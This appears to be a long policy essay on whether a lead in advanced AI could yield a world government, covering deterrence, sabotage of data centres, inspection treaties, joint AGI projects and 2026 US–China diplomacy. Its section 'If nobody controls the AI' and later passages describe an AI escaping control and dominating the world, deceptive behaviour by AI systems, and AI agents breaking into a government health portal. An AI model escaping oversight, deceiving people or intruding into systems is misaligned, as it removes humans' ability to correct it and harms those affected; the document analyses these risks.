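In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Weisiger doubts that anyone will get further than this. He argues that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. A single successful launch could do intolerable damage, so he finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike. He expects AGI to help armies on the battlefield, but he also expects opponents to adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have adapted to drones. Even a perfect strategist would sometimes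 lose to an unpredictable enemy. A cyberattack over the internet cannot reliably reach computers not connected to it.

Simple arithmetic supports him on the disarming strike. If a rival has 100 hidden warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one, and it could not rehearse the attack under real conditions.

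But the chances might not be independent, because an AI system that had secretly taken control of the rival's communications could stop every launch at once. Weisiger's argument also depends on hiding remaining easier than finding, and Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might change that. His reasoning is persuasive for AI that is somewhat better than human officers, but less so for a superintelligence that has had time to invent and build new weapons, since nobody has evidence about what such a system could do.

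Nuclear threats are also believable only when the state making them faces grave danger. No government is likely to start a nuclear war just because a rival's economy has begun to grow quickly. But by the time its survival is clearly at risk, the rival may already have effective missile defences.

### Why rivals might not wait

Other governments might attack before a leader gained a decisive advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to superintelligence implies that racing is dangerous. People who want the United States to race assume that the winner will be able to dominate everyone else. If China's leaders believe this too, they will see an American project as a threat to their country's survival, and they might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories to stop it. In a war game the paper cites, states that had fallen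 behind in an AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

Better security would not remove the danger. If spies can steal the project's research or its *model weights* (the numbers that store what an AI system has learned), rivals can easily keep up, but if spies cannot, rivals have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this dilemma. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing, so the United States would not need to race them. The project might stay secret, but its energy use and supply chain would be hard to hide. Or rivals might not attack because they expected to win, but that would mean a very close race with little time for safety.

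Katzke and Futerman also doubt that gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would see it coming and have time to copy it or intervene. This is a problem for Davidson's growth argument, which he limits to economics, setting aside military intervention.

Hendrycks and colleagues go further and claim that the threat of sabotage already deters any attempt at a strategic monopoly. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction. A rival could start by using spies and insiders to quietly spoil a training run, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It could then attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. Building data centres deep underground might take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still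 sabotage them.

This kind of deterrence is less dependable than the nuclear kind. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a government might not know how close a foreign project was to superintelligence, or might not believe that superintelligence was possible. A takeoff of a few weeks could end before the government decided how to respond. Sabotage would also usually only delay a project. Katzke and Futerman's reply about unaware rivals is an argument against racing in self-defence, but a company could still pull ahead for profit while foreign governments underestimated it.

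### From an AGI project to a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first successful AGI project might become a world government without intending to. The simplest way to decide what values and instructions the AGI will follow would be to give the project's governing board the final say, including over any later changes. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the board would control systems far more capable than any others. It might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop them from developing superintelligence. The board could choose to give this power away, for instance by publishing the model.

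The argument depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on how much of that improvement one project can achieve alone. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely but does not claim that it will produce a world government. Competitors might catch up soon, practical obstacles might slow AI, or governments might coordinate their response. The essay also assumes that the project can control its AI. Forethought calls its account of what a superintelligent project could do speculative, and describes the essay as work in progress on a line of research it does not plan to continue.

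A company is less likely than a state to end up in this position. Its government has far more force at its disposal, can watch what it does, and can take it over once its power becomes obvious. A state has no such authority above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until it shared the model. A coalition of states would be harder to pressure, since it would have more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the entire chip supply chain. (How states might run such a project jointly is a separate matter.)

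Davidson estimates how hard it would be for a company to outgrow the world economically. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while everyone else had about $400 trillion. If it had nine months before a competitor caught up, its capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's, reaching $512 trillion. He initially expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if everyone else stood still. In a later note, he said faster doubling had become more plausible to him, because better software might already have improved AI enormously before the company began to build.

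A company might also gain control of its government instead of fighting it. Kokotajlo imagines a company that uses advanced AI to lobby, organise campaigns and break rules where that helps. Small groups have often taken over large states from within, so comparing a company's military strength with a government's can be misleading. A government project carries the same danger because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, whoever controlled an AI able to defeat foreign armies would also have a decisive advantage over everyone at home. If the United States gained the power to rule the world, a handful of officials or executives might control that power.

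### Would the holder choose to rule?

Bostrom gives several reasons why people with a decisive advantage might not use it to form a singleton. Most people and governments value additional resources less as they acquire more. A state would not normally risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of making it ten times larger, even though the expected amount of territory is the same. Governments also tend to stop looking for gains once their situation is good enough, and some refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit. Officials often act as their role seems to require, without calculating what would bring them the most power. They know revolutions rarely turn out as planned, so they are wary of an irreversible step that nobody has taken before. People who could take power together may also fail to coordinate, and a takeover has drawbacks of its own.

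Several of these reasons would be weaker after an intelligence explosion. Advice from a superintelligence could reduce the uncertainty. If the leader could disarm its rivals without killing anyone, as Forethought imagines, it would face fewer moral objections and smaller losses than a country that had to win a nuclear war.

The leader might also feel forced to extend its authority abroad. Its advantage would end if another country built a similar system, so even a government with no wish to rule foreigners would be tempted to ban other countries from building one. To enforce the ban, it would have to inspect data centres in China, Russia and everywhere else, and punish any government that refused. It would then have binding authority in one field over even the strongest states, which would make it a limited world government.

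### Disarming rivals and governing people

A state or project with a lead in AI could be powerful enough to defeat every army and still be unable to collect taxes anywhere abroad. The table separates four things that such a leader might do.

| What the leader does | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defeats states that lack nuclear weapons | Better conventional weapons and cyberattacks | An empire, but no world government |
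| Stops every state from building rival AI | Reliable surveillance, and protection from nuclear retaliation | A world government with authority in one field |
| Makes every government follow its orders | Threats that rulers everywhere believe | A world government with wide powers |
| Keeps order among the world's people | Police, courts and officials everywhere, and widespread acceptance | A world state |

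Weisiger points to Iraq and Afghanistan as evidence that military strength does not guarantee political control. American forces captured Baghdad within about three weeks in 2003 but spent years fighting insurgents, and the Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan after almost 20 years of war. Weisiger doubts that AI-written propaganda would solve this problem, because there may be no message that can persuade people to act against their core interests. People who suspected a foreign AI was behind what they read might also resist more fiercely.

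Ruling foreigners by force also takes many people. At the ratio of soldiers to civilians that Piedmont used in southern Italy, occupying the rest of the world would take the United States more than 110 million troops for nearly eight billion people. No country could recruit so many, but machines controlled by AI might replace soldiers. Mearsheimer's point that missiles cannot occupy a country would then matter much less. AI could also read messages and watch cameras in every city at once, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow. The leader would still have to manufacture the machines and replace those it lost, so occupying the world would take longer than writing software.

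A state or project with a strategic monopoly might not need to occupy much territory. Around 1900 Britain ruled nearly 300 million Indians with only about a thousand senior civil servants, because a much larger Indian staff and many local princes cooperated. The leader in AI could similarly leave existing governments in charge of schools, policing and taxes, and punish rulers who disobeyed it on the few matters it cared about. This would be much easier than replacing those governments and would satisfy the definition of a world government. But people who obey only out of fear have a reason to rebel when they see a chance. Such a government would be a world state in Wendt's sense only if its subjects came to regard its use of force as legitimate.

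### If nobody controls the AI

All of this assumes that the AI does what its owners want. If it pursues its own goals and becomes powerful enough to dominate the world, its owners will lose their power along with everyone else. The AI could then be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but there might be no human government left, or no humans to govern. The reasons Bostrom gives for restraint might not apply to the AI, because it might value resources without limit and would not have a human official's sense of what the role permits.

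To gain a decisive advantage, a project would have to improve its AI so quickly that no rival could keep up. That speed would also make the project more likely to lose control of the AI, because it would leave little time to check whether methods that controlled one version still worked on the next. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each doing research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. They think a state that let this process run at full speed would probably lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and AI scientists disagree about it.

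A government might understand the danger of building superintelligence and still build it. Katzke and Futerman give the example of American leaders who believe their own superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control and threatening human survival. These leaders also see a 20 per cent chance that, if they hold back, China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If they consider all these outcomes equally bad, building first looks safer to them. China's leaders could reason in the same way, and each government would then take the risk mainly because it expected the other to.

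## Could states agree on a global authority without anyone dominating first?

If American and Chinese leaders are racing only because each expects the other to, an agreement to stop would make both safer. If the agreement also set up a body that could enforce it, a world government could form without anyone having a decisive advantage. The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | What states would give up | Who could block it | How others would check compliance | Likely result |
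|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body with inspectors | Freedom to build the most powerful AI | The United States or China | Tracking AI chips and how owners use them | An inspectorate, or a limited world government if it could shut down American and Chinese data centres |
| Joint AGI project | Separate national projects and sole control of the resulting AI | The United States, and perhaps the allies that supply its chips | Members' own staff inside the project | Shared control for members, and possibly dominance over everyone else |
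| Great-power bargain | Little for the great powers, more for the rest | Either of the two leading powers | Mostly the great powers' own intelligence services | Joint rule over weaker states, with no authority over the strongest |

### A treaty body that inspects data centres

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that any superintelligence built soon would escape control and probably kill everyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by two of its researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), proposes that states build an *Off Switch*, meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. States could build it before they agreed on whether to use it. Barnett and Scher hope it would lead to a worldwide halt, which might last decades. In their judgement, a halt would carry a low risk of war and of losing control of AI, while an American national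 project would carry a high risk of both. They leave many questions about monitoring open.

In November 2025, Scher, Barnett and two colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Owners would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility.

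A rough calculation shows how these limits fit together. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 chips would reach the ceiling after

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

which is about five years. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of catching a secret project, because it would need either a very long time or many more chips.

Open defiance would be much faster. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 such chips could pass the ceiling in about seven hours and reach a hundred times that limit within a month. To get close to the twelve months' warning that Baruch thought possible after the seizure of an atomic plant, the treaty body would need some physical control over the chips, such as hardware that stops working without regular permission from outside.

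Progress in software would also weaken the ceiling. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, in five years 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as 2.4 × 10²⁶ do today. The draft treaty therefore also bans some research. Research is harder to inspect than training, because a few people with a modest number of chips can do it.

The treaty could start with very few members. A UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. Two governments could therefore put nine-tenths of that computing power under inspection, but only if both agreed. Their positions are unequal, as those of the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946, and the United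 States would be giving up a lead. Inspection should be easier to accept than it was for Stalin, because satellites can already see large data centres and their power supplies.

Whether the body would be a world government depends on who has the power to shut down data centres. If its inspectors could only report violations, the United States and China would still have to decide how to respond to each other. If its own staff could shut down a data centre in either country, and neither government could quickly reverse the shutdown, the body would have binding authority over the strongest states in one field. No state has ever accepted such authority over a technology it considered vital to its security.

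### A joint project to build AGI

States could also build AGI together. The first AGI project might turn into a world government, so Forethought would prefer that a group of democratic countries run it under a temporary agreement. Forethought cites Intelsat as a precedent for agreeing to renegotiate later.

Intelsat began in August 1964, when the United States and a group of mostly Western countries agreed to run a worldwide satellite network. Votes depended on each member's investment, which reflected how much it expected to use the network. The American company Comsat started with 61 per cent of the votes, Western Europe had about 30.5 per cent, and Australia, Canada and Japan together had about 8.5 per cent. Important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so at first the Americans could not pass them without some European support. Governments began to renegotiate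 in 1969, and the permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and limited any member to 40 per cent of the votes.

This arrangement let a project start within months because it put off the hardest questions. The United States later accepted a smaller share, partly because it wanted foreign customers and partners, and because Europeans could threaten to build more of their own equipment. But in a project that had created superintelligence, the member with the most votes might need its partners less every year, so it would have little reason to honour a promise to renegotiate. The promise would be safer if the members trained the AI to obey only instructions approved by a valid vote, and if each member could check that the training had worked.

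Forethought wants votes to be weighted, because under one vote per country about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. It also wants the weights to be fixed, because after AGI a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and take control of a project that gave every person a vote. Fixed weights could become very unfair over time, and Forethought acknowledges that these aims conflict.

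The case for leaving out non-democracies is partly practical, since the United States would be unlikely to give up much power to a global democracy. Forethought also argues that going from one dictator to a hundred million people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. But the reaction of the excluded countries depends on their power as well as their populations, and China and Russia both have nuclear weapons. Forethought recognises that outsiders who feared a world government might steal the model weights or attack the project, and proposes offering them major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

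Those assurances would be hard to make credible once the project had a decisive advantage. A coalition of democracies would therefore form by agreement among its members but might end up dominating everyone else, so it is a poor example of how to reach a global authority without dominance.

In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a different version, in which a single multinational laboratory would do all advanced AI research and such research would be banned everywhere else. If China and the United States joined as equals, neither would have to dominate first. Like Baruch's proposed Atomic Development Authority, the laboratory would do the dangerous work itself. The members would still need inspectors to enforce the ban, so the proposal has all the difficulties of a treaty body, plus the problem of deciding who instructs the AI.

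### A bargain that other states join

The great powers could settle terms between themselves and then bring in other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They presented identical drafts in August 1967, and the treaty took effect in March 1970, after other countries won some changes. It let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, in return for a promise to negotiate about disarmament. All other members had to do without nuclear weapons and accept inspections.

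In an AI version of such an agreement, the United States and China might limit their own projects and stop selling advanced chips to countries that refused to join. They could start without anyone else's consent, though Russia, Britain and France could each veto a binding Security Council resolution. For most countries, this would feel much like a world government, since they could not change the rules or safely break them. But only China could enforce the rules on the United States, and vice versa.

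The closest thing to such a group met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration. It committed them to UN reform and talks on nuclear risks, and called the principle of state consent "of paramount importance" (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The declaration does not mention AI, and the three leaders proposed no specific changes to the UN (IANS, *Trump, Xi, Putin pledge nuclear-risk talks, UN reform*, 2026). Even so, some smaller countries feared that the three might make decisions affecting them without their participation, according to The Asian Age's *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on 'Peace Declaration'*. A bargain based on state consent would be unlikely to produce an authority that could overrule any of the three.

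### What governments had agreed by late 2026

| Arrangement | Date in 2026 | Content | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | First report on 1 July | Forty experts assess the evidence | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 6–7 July | All governments can discuss AI as equals | No |
| US–China AI dialogue | Announced 25 September | Talks, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | No more than a political promise |
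| White House accord | 29 September | Six companies accept internal controls and outside auditors | No, it is voluntary |
| Pax Silica declaration | 15 November | Ten countries will protect technology and supply chains | A political commitment |
| New American chip restrictions | 16 November | Less Chinese access to advanced chips, including rented ones abroad | Yes, under American law |
| Trump–Xi understanding | 19 November | Humans stay involved in major military decisions | No, it is not in writing |

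The only binding measure on this list is one the United States imposed without China's consent. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, not listed here, for signature in 2024, but it lets governments exempt anything they do for national security, which includes most of what a world authority would need to control.

The UN has been quick to start talks on AI. Members of its scientific panel serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates (EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). The panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). It also found more than 40 sets of AI rules and guidelines around the world, which are rarely tested to see whether they work (WAM, *AI moving faster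 than governments can keep up*, 2026).

Most governments at the UN seem to want more AI. Organisers received over 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue. Governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN has long treated the spread of AI as necessary and inevitable. A majority of states might therefore vote for a global fund for data centres long before voting for a global limit on them.

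Talks between the United States and China matter more for a limit. In September the two governments promised to hold a round of talks by November (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). They could not agree on a name for the talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Trump's preferred term, while Beijing kept "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

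Even the incident channel would first require each government to make its companies report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. One likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country, as Australia says OpenAI agents did to one of its government health portals. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

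Bessent described the understanding on military AI after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. No written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chinese state media did report that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how it would check the other's compliance. The two militaries were also still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, and disagreements among American officials were partly responsible for the slow progress, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

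Trump and Xi want different things from global institutions. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that Trump told the Shenzhen summit the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. China says it wants the UN to have a central role (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Xi has also offered developing countries open-source AI as an alternative to costly Western systems, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China risks little by supporting the UN while it can rely on the United States to block any institution with real power, so its position is weak evidence of whether it would accept inspectors.

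Some leaders of AI companies have called for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. VOA reports that on 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI. Companies can slow their own work, but each has a reason not to do so alone, and none can make commitments for China. The leaders' statements matter mostly because politicians who want an agreement can now cite them.

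### Could AI make institutions faster?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. People would still deliberate at about their usual speed. If events moved ten times as fast, the thirteen days American leaders spent on the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to about 31 hours. Some of Kennedy's advisers changed their minds during the crisis, and they might not have done so with that little time.

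AI could also do some of the work of diplomacy. If it speeds up a fraction *f* of a process by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI does half the work of making a treaty a thousand times as fast, the treaty still takes about half as long as before. To keep up with technology moving ten times as fast, AI would have to cut the total time by at least nine-tenths, and drafting rarely takes up that much of it. Diplomats negotiated the nuclear test ban in under three years, but thirty years later it is still not in force because some governments don't want to ratify it.

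Some evidence suggests that AI can help people agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2024 on a system that reads the opinions of a small group and writes a statement meant to suit everyone. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. But they were discussing public policy with fellow citizens and, unlike governments, had no armies and no secrets to protect. A government that thought its rival had better AI might also distrust any compromise the AI proposed.

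Verification may offer the largest gain. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and international experts developed equipment that could test a nuclear warhead and show only whether it passed, without revealing its design. An AI inspector could similarly check a company's code, report any violations and delete everything else it had read. However, both governments would need to trust the inspector, and the UN panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio cites growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Better tools may also not be enough, since the United States and Russia never put the nuclear equipment into regular use.

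Institutions could also save time by making decisions in advance. States might agree now that a halt would begin automatically if tests showed that an AI system could replace human AI researchers. They would then have finished the slow negotiations before the emergency, much as the Security Council could act within 17 days in 2001 because states had accepted its authority in 1945. But governments would have to give up the power to reconsider, and they have resisted that more than anything else.

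### Would public support make a difference?

Opinion surveys suggest that a world government is less unpopular than most politicians might assume. Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed more than 40,000 people in 17 countries for *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024). They gave randomly chosen groups different descriptions of whether the government would be democratic and whether it would deal only with global issues such as climate change, to see how the description changed people's answers.

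Support was higher for a democratic world government and for one limited to global issues. Most respondents in nearly every country favoured a government that was both. The exception was the United States, whose consent any agreement on AI would need most. The result supports a limited federation more than a world state, but respondents did not have to consider what their own country would lose, and few would have thought about foreign inspectors closing a local data centre or a world parliament raising their taxes.

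Americans may be more willing to support limits on AI than to support a world government. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64 per cent thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proved safe, or ever. The poll doesn't show that they would let a foreign authority send inspectors to enforce a ban, which is harder to accept than the ban itself.

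Political scientists disagree about how much the public influences policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American opinion with what the government did on 1,779 proposed policies between 1981 and 2002. After they controlled for the preferences of wealthy people and interest groups, average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect. Critics reply that average and wealthy Americans agree on most issues, which makes their separate influence hard to measure.

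The public has played a larger role in arms control. Jeffrey Knopf found in a 1998 study that protest movements had helped push American governments into talks with the Soviet Union. About a million people demonstrated against the nuclear arms race in New York in June 1982, and the Reagan administration opened talks on long-range missiles that month. But those talks were about reducing weapons, and each government kept control of its own. In 1946, when most Americans told Gallup they wanted a world government, their leaders did not create one. Public pressure therefore seems more likely to make governments negotiate than to make them give up sovereignty. It would also have to work in China, where voters cannot remove the government.

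### When a partial lead buys agreement

An agreement could also depend on one side's dominance. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), some people who expect the first superintelligence to give its owner overwhelming power hope that a coalition of democracies will get ahead and then use its lead to press others into a treaty against the spread of superintelligence. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's version, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in China's affairs.

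A simple bargaining model shows when a lead would help. Suppose the winner of a race gets control worth 1, and racing costs each side *c* because it might lead to war or to losing control of the AI. The leader thinks it has a chance *p* of winning, while the follower puts the leader's chance at *q*. The leader will accept any share of control worth at least *p* − *c*, and the follower will let it have up to *q* + *c*. They can therefore agree only if

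p − q ≤ 2c.

If *c* is 0.1, and the Americans think they have an 80 per cent chance of winning while the Chinese think the Americans have a 50 per cent chance, no division satisfies both. If a clearer lead raises the Chinese estimate to 70 per cent, the two sides can agree on an American share between 70 and 80 per cent. The lead helps by making the likely winner clearer, and it doesn't have to be decisive. Stronger evidence that the race itself is dangerous would also help, by raising *c*. McGuire told VOA that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. That sort of disagreement about who would win makes a deal difficult.

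The model assumes that both sides keep their promises. If the American lead were growing, China would have reason to fear new demands the following year and might prefer to sabotage American projects while it still could. China could protect itself by keeping its nuclear weapons or by taking its share of the benefits in advance, but the new authority would have less power over China the better protected it was.

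Smaller sources of leverage have worked before. Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to ban trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to abandon a secret nuclear weapons programme, and South Korea depended too much on American protection and finance to refuse. Neither case involved pressure on a great power.

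For AI, the nearest equivalent would be control over chips. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed the Pax Silica declaration on technology and supply chains in November, according to ANI. Taiwan and the Netherlands, the homes of TSMC and ASML, have not signed it. A coalition that included both could offer chips only to countries that accepted its safety rules and inspectors.

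Whether a global authority would be formed by agreement depends on what would happen to a country that refused to join. A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol would have lost some trade. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, it would face an opponent that might soon be able to disarm it. Carneiro would have called this coercion, since he counted the threat of an Inca army as force. A chip coalition would be somewhere in between. China could refuse to join and keep developing its own chips, though Bessent thinks it is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
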